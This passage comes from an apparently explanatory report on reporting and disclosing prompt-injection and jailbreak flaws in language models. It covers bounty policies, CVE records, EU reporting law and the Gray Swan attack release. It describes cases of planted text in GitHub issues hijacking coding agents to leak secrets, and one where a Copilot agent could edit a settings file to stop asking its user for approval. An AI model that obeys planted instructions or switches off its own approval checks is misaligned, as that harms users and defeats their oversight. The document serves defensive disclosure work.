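- **Supplying the right details.** The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Most collect the model's name, but developers said they also need its version and how the reporter reached it, such as through a website, an API or another company's product.
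- **Reaching everyone affected.** Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations. But there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
- **Handling illegal material.** Merely possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime, so a reporter could break the law by attaching evidence. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this.

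Flaw reports are hard to share, which matters most for open-weight models because many separate companies may need the same warning. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system that can send one report to several recipients.

On the form, the reporter first indicates whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. The software stops reports of such material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. For other reports, the answers determine which further fields appear. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

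Once the reporter selects the affected model, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, a coordinator and public databases of AI incidents. The reporter chooses among them, and the software sends the report by email or directly into the recipient's system. The report is in a standard machine-readable format, so recipients can convert it to their usual form. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves.

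The idea of routing reports by model came earlier. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposed that coordination centres tag reports and let organisations subscribe to the tags. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for instance, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity.

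Tags could be even more useful to integrators than to developers. A small company that runs Llama 3.3 could subscribe to the same tag as Meta and learn about a flaw even if Meta had never heard of the company. This addresses the lack of a list of products built on a model more directly than any other arrangement described so far. But an attacker could subscribe too, so the coordination centre would have to vet subscribers or send most of them only a warning and a recommended defence. FLARE-AI's design similarly provides public information to incident databases and full technical details to developers.

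FLARE-AI does not yet solve the problem for open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues defer work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning and other parts of the AI supply chain. The model developers they consulted included Meta, Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA, but not Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The researchers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Its value depends heavily on whether recipients act on the reports it sends.

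### Which developers accept reports of prompt injection?

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports the largest survey of reporting channels, covering 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked a channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws.

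Ten of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection accepted it, but only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks. These are small numbers, and policies change often. One reason Google gave for rejecting jailbreaks was that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session".

The policies mostly cover a company's own products, so it is unclear where to report a flaw in weights that someone else is running. For example, OpenAI's safety bounty programme, launched in March 2026, accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a victim's agent if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI names its browser and ChatGPT Agent as examples of covered products but does not mention gpt-oss, its open-weight model family.

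When OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it invited reports through a competition. Participants could submit up to five previously unknown problems, each with a detailed, reproducible report (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). The competition was not a permanent channel, but someone who finds a flaw in gpt-oss now might still be able to use the bounty programme, because OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

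Google also accepts reports of prompt injection against its own AI systems, within the limits described above. It has a separate reward programme for open-source software, but in October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities there after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Anyone who finds a flaw in Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, should first ask which programme covers it.

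Piao and colleagues count Meta, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the nine companies with the most developed approach to reports of AI flaws. Meta may reject an AI flaw that the reporter cannot reproduce consistently. Hugging Face, where many people download open weights, says its list of accepted categories is not exhaustive, so it may be worth contacting about a derived model whose maker has disappeared.

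A reporter can look for a contact at Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in the same places that Piao and colleagues searched. Many companies list a contact for vulnerability reports in a file called security.txt on their website. Others use a bounty platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Huntr, or give an address on a security page. The survey suggests that most model developers have some reporting channel, but that many policies do not mention AI flaws, let alone flaws in another company's product.

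If the policy is unclear about whether a flaw qualifies, the reporter can send the security contact a short description and ask where to send the details. This keeps working attack text out of a general inbox. If the company doesn't answer, CERT/CC is a reasonable next step. A company that refuses to pay a reward may still find the information useful, since some companies accept AI reports through a separate channel that offers no reward.

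People who report a flaw now need stronger evidence that it is real than they did a year or two ago. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, says Google had already warned in March about automated reports of invented bugs and trivial problems. A report that states how many runs succeeded and describes the set-up exactly should be easier to tell apart from these. Some programmes also require people to disclose whether they used AI to find the flaw or write the report.

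### When the base model is a secret

A reporter can't notify a model's developer without knowing which model the product uses, which isn't always clear. A prominent example from March 2026 is Composer 2, then a new coding model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Users spotted references to Kimi, Moonshot's family of models. In the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user asked Cursor to confirm the connection and explain why its release announcement and documentation had not mentioned it.

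Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 and describes how Cursor trained it further, first on code and then on simulated programming tasks in the same harness its customers use.

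Moonshot responded in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. The product therefore involved three companies: Moonshot as model developer, Fireworks AI as hosting provider, and Cursor as integrator and maker of the derived model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor later built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 too.

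The dispute was about credit and openness, and nobody had reported a security flaw. Composer 2 can read files, search the web and run commands, so planted text could reach it by several routes. A researcher who had found a flaw at launch would probably have told only Cursor, even though any weakness Composer 2 inherited from Kimi K2.5 might also affect unrelated products.

Now that Composer 2's base model is known to be Kimi K2.5, a researcher who finds that planted text hijacks Composer 2 can try the same text on Kimi's public weights. If Kimi fails too, Moonshot should get a report. If it doesn't, Cursor's training or software is the more likely cause, though the test isn't conclusive because the two models differ so much. Cursor is in the best position to test the Composer weights separately from its editor, so the researcher should request that test in the report to Cursor.

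Licences could make such cases rarer. The forum post quotes a condition in Kimi K2.5's licence that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. This would not help with most small products, where the reporter may have the least chance of identifying the model by other means.

A reporter who doesn't know which model a product uses should say so instead of guessing. Zheng and colleagues found that asking the product which model it uses is unreliable. Longpre and colleagues added an "unknown" option to FLARE-AI because the original form forced reporters to select a model even when they didn't know it. Reporters can put clues, such as a name in an error message, in a separate note marked as unconfirmed.

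The report can then ask the integrator either to identify the model in confidence or to forward the relevant part to the developer. An integrator that wants to conceal its supplier may refuse, but a coordinator might be able to obtain the name without making it public. A reporter who strongly suspects a particular model can test its public weights before contacting its developer, to avoid sending attack text to a company unconnected to the product.

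### What to record

A report needs enough detail for the recipient to repeat the test on the same system. A model's name is not enough, because companies release several versions under similar names and other people compress or alter them. Someone with access to the weights can give a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. If the recipient's files produce the same checksums, both parties can be practically certain they are testing identical weights.

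The report should include the chat template and settings for the same reason. The settings include the system prompt, the degree of compression, whether the model reasons before answering, and how much randomness the software allows in choosing words. The reporter should also name the software that runs the model and state which role the planted text had. Without these details, a developer who can't reproduce the failure may spend days looking for a fault that is in somebody else's template.

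The reporter should repeat each test and state the number of attempts, the number of successes, and what counted as a success. A model that resists an attack in 20 runs may still be vulnerable. If the runs are independent, an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate above 3% with 95% confidence takes about 100 failures in a row.

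The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time. Six successes in ten runs would be weak evidence, because an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed six or more times about 38% of the time. Such an attack would succeed 15 or more times in 20 runs only about 2% of the time. A reporter whose first results are close to the threshold should run more tests before submitting.

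A threshold like OpenAI's saves reviewers from chasing results they can't reproduce. It also excludes some dangerous flaws, because an outsider who can email thousands of customers doesn't need an attack that works half the time. For a flaw with a low success rate, the report should explain how many attempts an outsider could realistically make and whether anyone would notice them.

The reporter should also run the same task without the planted text. If the agent sometimes makes the harmful call anyway, the planted text is not the only cause, and the recipient may also have an ordinary reliability problem to fix.

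### A report in two parts

The IBM team's penetration test of a GitHub assistant is one example. Eykholt and colleagues do not reproduce their reports or give success counts, so the sample report below uses the published facts and describes what a full report would add.

The integrator clearly needs a report. Whether a model developer needs one too depends on how its model responds to the false bug report when tested with simulated tools and the model's recommended settings. The published account doesn't include this test. The second part of the example assumes that at least one model failed it.

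| Item | Part for the integrator | Part for the model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | An issue from a stranger can make the assistant run commands on its server and reach other projects' code | The model believes a false error report over the code in front of it and follows instructions in the report |
| Model | Name, version and checksums of every model in the assistant, and where each one runs | The same details for the model concerned, and whether it is the original release or a derived model |
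| Template | The template in use, and the role the software gives to issue text | The developer's own template, with the issue supplied as a tool result |
| Settings | The assistant's actual settings and system prompts | The recommended settings, with any differences listed |
| Success count | Successful runs out of all runs in the complete assistant, with a harmless issue for comparison | Successful runs out of all runs on the bare model, with the same comparison |
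| Permissions | Commands the assistant may run, its outbound connections, and its access to stored repositories | Simulated tools only |
| Effect | Control of the container, access to other projects' code, and possible security holes in proposed changes | The model requests changes that match the false report; nothing is executed |
| Suggested repair | Remove text the owner cannot see, isolate the commands, and limit storage access to the project in question | Train the model on false evidence as well as planted orders |
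| Confidential evidence | Planted text, logs, details of the misused commands, and internal addresses | Planted text and full records of the test runs |
| Who else knows | Other recipients, and any plans to publish | The same, with the integrator's name only if it agrees |

Because the assistant combined the answers of several models, a successful attack on the whole product doesn't show which model was misled. The tester would have to run the bare-model test on each one and might need to send the second part to more than one developer. If no model failed, the fault would more likely lie in how the assistant combined their answers or presented the issue to them, and the integrator's part would be enough.

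The part of the report that goes to the developer leaves out the container, the storage and the command checks, because the developer can't repair them and a leak of those details could help someone attack the integrator. It also leaves out the integrator's system prompts unless the failure depends on them, in which case the two companies can agree on how much to share.

An outside researcher would have had trouble completing the integrator's part. The IBM team had the assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. A researcher with an ordinary GitHub account could have described the planted issue, the assistant's replies and the effect on their own repository, but not the models' checksums or settings. They could mark those fields "unknown" and ask the integrator to fill them in.

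The integrator may not have a full record either. Eykholt and colleagues found that logs did not always include agents' internal activity, such as their reasoning and the results of their actions. The reporter should therefore save every input and reply, with timestamps, so that the integrator can match them to whatever logs it has.

Researchers should stop testing once they have shown that an attack works. If a test exposes another customer's files, they can report what kind of data was accessible and how they confirmed it, without including the files. They should send the planted text and logs only to recipients who need them to reproduce the flaw, preferably through an encrypted channel. Other recipients can work from the summary, the affected versions and the suggested fix, which may be all an integrator needs to switch off a dangerous permission.

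## Do these flaws get public identifiers and advisories, and how much detail is published?

Companies that don't receive a private report of a flaw depend on public disclosure to learn about it. An advisory describes the flaw and what to do about it. A CVE record gives it an identifier that security software can match to the products a company runs. Flaws in the software around a model sometimes get both, but a tendency in the model's weights usually gets neither, so integrators whom nobody knew to contact may never hear of it.

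### What a CVE record needs

CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers. Many are companies that issue them for their own products, and others are coordinators or research groups. They all follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25. A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, and link to a public source other than the record itself.

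Under the CVE rules, authorities should issue an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and add the fixed versions to the record once there are any. The lack of a complete fix for prompt injection is therefore no reason to refuse a CVE. Authorities also must not base the decision solely on the type of technology, and AI is given as an example in the rules.

The label for a flaw's type usually comes from a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Unlike a CVE number, a CWE number identifies a general kind of weakness that many products can have. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model can't distinguish that data from the developer's directions. A company can't determine from a flaw's CWE number whether its own software has that flaw.

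GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems, had a prompt injection flaw that an attacker could use to steal the contents of a private issue. This flaw suits a CVE record well. The Common Weakness Enumeration listing for CVE-2024-3303 gives the affected versions, and the table compares them with what a record for a model's weights could contain.

| Part of the record | GitLab's flaw | A model's tendency to follow planted instructions |
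|---|---|---|
| Product | GitLab's Enterprise Edition | The released weights, and an unknown number of derived models |
| Affected versions | 16.0 up to 17.6.5, 17.7 up to 17.7.4, and 17.8 up to 17.8.2, not including the last version in each range | The original release, and copies that others have renamed, compressed or trained further |
| Type | CWE-1427 | Perhaps CWE-1427, but with no single faulty component |
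| Fixed versions | 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 | At best, new weights that attackers hijack less often |

A company that runs GitLab can compare its version number with those ranges to see whether to upgrade, but a fine-tuned copy of a model has no such number, and the fine-tuning may have made it more or less vulnerable than the original. A record also marks each version as affected, unaffected or unknown. Those labels fit poorly when training like SecAlign's makes hijacking rarer but doesn't end it.

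Another rule could exclude many attacks on models. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detection or protection should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or incorrectly implemented. Training against injection and guard models are arguably such methods, so a new wording that defeats one of them might not qualify for a CVE.

### The model or the application?

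The CVE Program formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. In October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Participants called for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. No final version of the playbook appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the draft position in those minutes is the latest public one. The rules revised in August add no test for flaws in models.

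The chip and software company NVIDIA makes the fullest case for the group's position. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for a CVE on a model. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and the problem must be specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks almost no attack passes either test. It compares these attacks to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application, not the database.

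NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, for weights deliberately poisoned during training. Such weights are a distinct file with a reproducible defect, so users can look for that file and remove it. The CVE rules also allow an identifier for a product modified to make it malicious. The model that Semgrep's researchers retrained to write insecure code would be a candidate if anyone distributed it.

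NVIDIA publishes open-weight models and would have to deal with any CVEs issued against them. Its second test is still a good one, because a record that only repeats that language models follow planted instructions would help nobody. But the answer is sometimes yes. GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed some real attacks from GitHub that failed against four other models, and an integrator who knew this could switch models.

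The comparison with SQL is weaker, because language models offer integrators no safeguard as dependable as a parameterised query.

The CVE rules apply a similar test when several products are vulnerable because they use the same component. If there is a secure way to use the component, each vulnerable product must get its own CVE. If there isn't, the authority must issue a single CVE for the shared problem. Designs such as FIDES suggest that integrators can use an easily hijacked model fairly securely, though with a large loss of usefulness. That favours separate records for products, in line with the working group.

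A drawback of separate records is that they don't have to be linked. A record published in November 2026 covers DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source agent from the developer esengine. It lists versions up to 2.52.0 as affected and 2.53.0 as fixed, but it doesn't identify any model. An integrator running the same model in different software would have no reason to find the record. If part of the problem lay in the weights, upgrading the agent to 2.53.0 would not fix that part in other products that use the model.

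### How consistently do flaws get identifiers?

By mid-November 2026, only 29 CVE records used CWE-1427. By comparison, VulnCheck, a single numbering authority, published 8,311 records of all kinds in 180 days.

The 29 are an undercount, because some prompt injection flaws go into other categories. Under the guidance for CWE-1427, an indirect injection or a jailbreak may have a different root cause and need another CWE number. Authorities don't seem to apply this consistently. VulnCheck used CWE-1427 for an indirect injection in Vibe-Trading, where instructions planted in a document or web page could make the agent run commands. A fuller count requires classifying the records independently, as Maugeri did in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025), using a system of AI agents on records from 2021 to 2025.

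Authorities and vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. VulnCheck issued a CVE for REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant could reveal its system prompt to a logged-in user, but Microsoft does not consider that kind of disclosure a vulnerability. The REMS record lists no fixed version, so a flaw can get an identifier before it has a fix.

CVE records can also arrive late. The Vibe-Trading flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, became public on July 29, 2026, but its CVE record did not appear until October 21. A company that relied on CVE records to find vulnerable software would have missed the flaw for those twelve weeks.

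### Bounties without advisories

Three well-documented cases received no public identifier or advisory. The security engineer Aonan Guan found that text planted in GitHub issues, comments or the titles of proposed changes could hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The hijacked agents exposed access keys and other secrets. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University as Guan's collaborators.

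The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes what the companies did with the reports:

- Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. It paid $100 in November and added security advice to its documentation.
- GitHub first called the flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026.
- Google paid an amount that it has not disclosed.

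None of them issued a CVE or published an advisory. In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, Lyons (2026) quotes Guan as knowing "for sure" that some users were still on a vulnerable version. Those users had set their software to stay on a particular release, as programmers often do to avoid unexpected changes. Security teams received no notice to act on, and vulnerability scanners couldn't look for the flaws by identifier.

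Prompt injection flaws can get public identifiers, though the companies stayed silent about theirs. A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got one in June 2026. According to *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the agent could fetch any page on one well-known website without asking its user. An attacker who had planted instructions could use those requests to leak data. The entry lists the first affected version and the version that fixed the flaw.

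That flaw also needed a successful injection, but the record could describe it as an overly broad approval rule. A record could probably have described Guan's findings in a similar way, by listing the versions of each integration that exposed secrets to a hijacked agent. Under the current rules, an authority should disclose a flaw and issue an identifier if people other than the supplier have to act on it, and users on old versions did have to act. Anthropic can now do this itself, because it became a numbering authority for its own software and services on July 28, 2026, as Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

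All three agents ran on closed models, which their providers could retrain or filter without asking anyone. Silence about the flaws did harm because customers controlled which version of the integration they ran. With an open-weight model, the integrator also controls the copy of the model, so silence would leave more of the product unfixed.

Suppose a developer learns that its model readily follows instructions in one kind of tool result. It reduces the weakness through further training and publishes new weights, but the release notes mention only better performance. The company behind the email assistant considers the upgrade optional and puts it off because testing would take weeks. An advisory would have given the company a reason to hurry and a precaution it could take that day, such as requiring users to approve each message exactly as the assistant will send it.

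Attackers need the advisory less. They can download both versions and search for attacks that work only on the older one.

An advisory also has to reach the right companies. At a July 2026 forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said it is hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it, because names are inconsistent and identifiers incomplete (notes published by the CVE Program, 2026). Olandt recommended that a product's list of components include a standard reference to the source of each one. An integrator could do the same for a model by recording the release, the checksums of its files and, for a derived model, the parent. It could then search for advisories on any of these.

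### Should every successful injection be a disclosure?

The security researcher Michael Bargury objects to treating successful injections as vulnerabilities at all. His *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues mainly against secrecy. Vendors ask researchers to report injections privately, but Bargury argues that privacy makes sense only while a vendor prepares a fix. In his view, blocking one prompt doesn't fix the flaw, because somebody will find another that works, often on the same day. Announcing that the flaw is "fixed" then misleads users, whose agent an attacker can still take over.

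Bargury proposes treating injections like malware instead. Security companies share what they find as soon as possible so that everyone can defend against it, rather than privately reporting each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Publishing an injection also shows buyers what can go wrong with a powerful agent, and puts pressure on the vendor that chose to make it so powerful. Bargury still supports disclosure when a vendor has taken a risk without realising it, but wants such reports to be "about the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt".

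The volume of attacks supports this, because a separate identifier for each would overwhelm the people who have to read them. Participants in the Gray Swan competition produced a larger number of successful attacks in a few weeks than the number of CVE records VulnCheck published in half a year.

One argument for publicly tracking prompt injection flaws is that they can cause the same damage as ordinary software bugs. As The Next Web points out, a stolen access key is equally useful to a thief in either case. Tracking also warns users of old versions and lets outsiders see which vendors respond. Zafran, a security company, argues that the lack of identifiers for AI problems delays repairs after the problems are discovered. The CVE rules call for one identifier per independently fixable flaw, so tracking would not require a record for every prompt. A hundred wordings that exploit the same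 carelessly granted permission would share one identifier.

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a flaw in an AI tool every day in August 2025. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first fifteen reports, which cover ten products or product families, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. Some vendors fixed the problem, and two of the flaws had CVE numbers. In what Willison calls "an alarming number of cases", the vendor had not fixed the flaw within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed, and he published it anyway so that users could protect themselves.

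Willison's impression is that fixing most of the unfixed flaws would have made the tools much less useful. This fits Bargury's view that such risks are design choices. But the flaws with CVE numbers had specific causes that a vendor could remove. For instance, the Copilot agent could edit a settings file to stop asking its user for approval. A vendor that treated every injection as an unavoidable risk would have missed this fixable flaw.

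The two sides largely agree that users should know what an attacker can make an agent do. They differ mostly over what should happen before publication, and the sensible answer depends on what the researcher has found. A faulty approval rule or an exposed secret deserves a private report, a short wait and a CVE. One more wording that hijacks a model already known to be easy to hijack doesn't justify the same process. A kind of text that works far better on one model than on others is an intermediate case. It may not meet the rules for a CVE, but the model's developer can still publish an advisory that identifies the affected weights.

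Prompt injections are harder to share safely than malware. Bargury notes that security companies share a malicious file's hash, a kind of checksum that defenders can use to block the file but attackers can't turn back into the virus. Injections have no good equivalent, because an attacker can change the hash by changing a single word, and the attack may still work. Sharing an injection in a useful form usually means sharing its text, which attackers can reuse immediately.

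### When should the details appear?

People who find a flaw in ordinary software often withhold the details until a fix is out and users have had time to install it, which leaves attackers with fewer targets. The CVE Program lets the people involved decide when to disclose the details.

This reasoning doesn't hold for open weights, because some copies of the old version will stay in use indefinitely. Waiting until they are all gone would mean never publishing, but publishing on the day the new weights appear would expose every integrator still testing them. Rehberger's experience also suggests that a fix may not come at all.

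An advisory can omit the attack text and still tell integrators what they need to know to decide what to do today: which weights are affected, what kind of outside content can carry the attack, what the agent might do, and which limits would prevent it. A CVE record doesn't require the attack text either, because its public source only has to describe the specific flaw well enough to support the record. An advisory without the attack text can therefore appear early, once the integrators known to be most exposed have had a few days to switch off a dangerous permission.

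The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* similarly recommends that AI companies who find flaws in other people's software describe protective measures for users who cannot update immediately. Those users may include most users of open-weight models.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the attack text. The developer needs it for training, integrators need it to test whether their products are vulnerable, and independent researchers need it to check a claimed repair. Struppek and colleagues could show that a jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked on the next only because someone had published the jailbreak. But the attack text is also the detail that saves an attacker the most work. Someone with the weights could probably find another attack, but many people who would use a ready-made one would not make the effort.

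These are reasons to publish the advisory on a fixed date, whether or not new weights exist, and to release the attack text later or only to people who will test with it. The length of the delay should depend on how well the text works on versions people still run and how easily an attacker could adapt it to other products.

### The Gray Swan release, seen from Qwen

The organisers of the Gray Swan competition had to make these choices for thousands of working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released different material to different people:

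- **The public** got the test environment without the attack texts, and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B that had not worked on any closed model.
- **The participating laboratories** got the complete attack data for their own models and for the open-weight ones.
- **The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI** got everything.
- **Other researchers** can ask the organisers to run a model against the full benchmark.

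The paper also describes its five most general groups of attacks only in outline, to prevent misuse. One group contains the near-identical attacks that worked on nine models. Withholding the details makes sense because text that works in many places with small changes is the most useful to an attacker.

The choice to publish these 95 attacks is harder to defend from the standpoint of a company that builds on Qwen. The attacks failed on closed models, so publishing them puts those models' users at little risk, but all of them had worked on Qwen. When the researchers replayed attacks on the models they came from, the Qwen attacks worked again about half the time or more, so publication left Qwen's customers at risk.

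The filter also doesn't cover other open-weight models. Many of the Qwen attacks worked on other vulnerable models in the replays. The paper gives no separate figure for how well the 95 worked on Kimi, DeepSeek or SecAlign.

Even for closed models, the filter can miss working attacks because the researchers tried each attack only once per model. If an attack had a 5% chance of working on each of the ten closed models in the replay, and the trials were independent, it would fail on all ten about 60% of the time and look safe to publish.

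There are reasonable arguments for the release. Nobody has a list of Qwen's integrators, so a public file may be the only way to get test cases to them, and Alibaba can train on the same file. Participants also wrote the attacks for particular scenarios that they knew more about than an outsider normally would, so many of the attacks would need rewriting before they worked on a real product. Qwen was already the easiest model to hijack in the replays, so 95 more examples may not have helped attackers much.

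This defence works only if Qwen's integrators know the file exists and have time to use it. Alibaba is not among the competition's named partners, and the paper mentions no advance warning to Alibaba or to companies that host Qwen. The partner laboratories, some of which compete with Alibaba, received more data about attacks on Qwen than the public did. They can use that data to strengthen their own models, but they can't retrain the copies of Qwen that integrators run.

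A fairer test would be whether an attack still works on any widely used model, open or closed, and whether the people running that model have had a chance to respond. The organisers could have sent the 95 attacks to Alibaba and the larger hosting companies with a publication date. A public advisory naming Qwen3 VL 235B could have listed the permissions for everyone else to restrict before that date.

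## What does the law require developers and integrators to report?

A company can usually decide whether to publish an advisory about a model, but it has less choice about reporting attacks on its product to the authorities. The EU and China have the broadest reporting rules. Legislators wrote these rules for ordinary software, so it is often unclear how they apply to a model's weights.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires now

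The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. It places most duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets a product under their own name. For a product built on an open-weight model, the manufacturer is normally the integrator.

Most of the act applies only from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products that were already on sale. A manufacturer must report two kinds of event:

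- **An actively exploited vulnerability**, for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.
- **A severe incident** affecting the product's security, such as one that harms its ability to protect sensitive data or lets malicious code run.

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what happened and how they can protect themselves.

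The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, which may be later than the first complaint. Under the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a manufacturer is aware once a prompt initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty". An integrator should record that time itself, because the reporting platform has no field for it in reports of exploited vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

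A researcher's test doesn't trigger these duties. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) gives the example of a flaw that ethical hackers report through a bounty programme and that shows no sign of earlier malicious use. The manufacturer may report such a flaw voluntarily.

Some agents fall outside the act. The Commission approved its final guidance on the act in July 2026. According to the summary in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the act covers an app or browser extension that runs on the user's device, but generally not a web application that people use only through a browser. Two email assistants with the same model and weakness could therefore have different reporting duties. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

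### Telling the developer of a component

Article 13(6) comes closest to requiring an integrator to warn a model developer. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and must share any fix it has written.

This duty does not apply until 11 December 2027, so an integrator that finds a flaw in an open-weight model in December 2026 has no duty under this act to tell the model's developer. A product that was on the market before the 2027 date is exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it.

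The Commission's draft limits the duty to vulnerabilities in the component itself, in the version the manufacturer uses. The duty doesn't cover flaws that arise only from combining the component with other code, though the Commission encourages manufacturers to pass on what they learn. If the component is a model, the bare-model test would help show whether a flaw is in the model itself or arises only from the combination.

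The duty also has exceptions that could matter a great deal for models. A manufacturer need not report a flaw in a component that no longer has a maintainer, or one for which the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions and fixes. The second exception might cover an integrator that has fine-tuned a model and doesn't plan to adopt later releases. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance also excuses a manufacturer that can confirm the maintainer already knows about the vulnerability. Every model developer knows that outsiders can sometimes hijack its model, so an integrator could try to use this exception to report nothing. That would defeat the duty's purpose if the integrator had found a kind of text that hijacks the model unusually well, because the developer may not know about that text.

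### Are weights a component, and is prompt injection a vulnerability?

The act defines a component as hardware or software intended for integration into a larger system. A published model is intended for integration, but it is less clear that weights are software, which the act defines as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". In its draft, the Commission explains computer code as machine code or source code. Weights are neither, since they are numbers that a program reads. But a model release usually includes some code and a chat template, and the product can't work without the weights. The Commission's explanation doesn't mention weights, so whether they count as software remains open.

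The legal status of the model's weights matters mainly for Article 13(6). Article 14 concerns vulnerabilities in the whole product, and an email assistant that forwards private mail on a stranger's instructions is insecure regardless of that status.

Prompt injection seems to fit the act's definition of a vulnerability, "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. One objection is that if susceptibility to injection always counted, selling any agent might seem unlawful. From December 2027, manufacturers may sell only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and no current model resists every injection.

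The act probably avoids that result because the requirement depends on a risk assessment, and a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively in practical conditions. An assistant that can write only to approved recipients might pass where one that can write to anyone would not. But the Commission's account of known exploitable vulnerabilities doesn't discuss prompt injection, and it leaves the relationship between this act and the AI Act to possible later guidance.

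An integrator whose product has been attacked doesn't need to wait until it is settled whether the model's behaviour was a vulnerability. If a hijacked assistant leaked sensitive mail, the event could qualify as a severe incident even if that is still in doubt. Filing a report does not in itself increase the company's liability, so reporting is the safer choice when in doubt.

### Open-source stewards

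The act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, which are organisations other than manufacturers that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains an agent framework could be one. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in the software's development. It must report severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for that development. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules.

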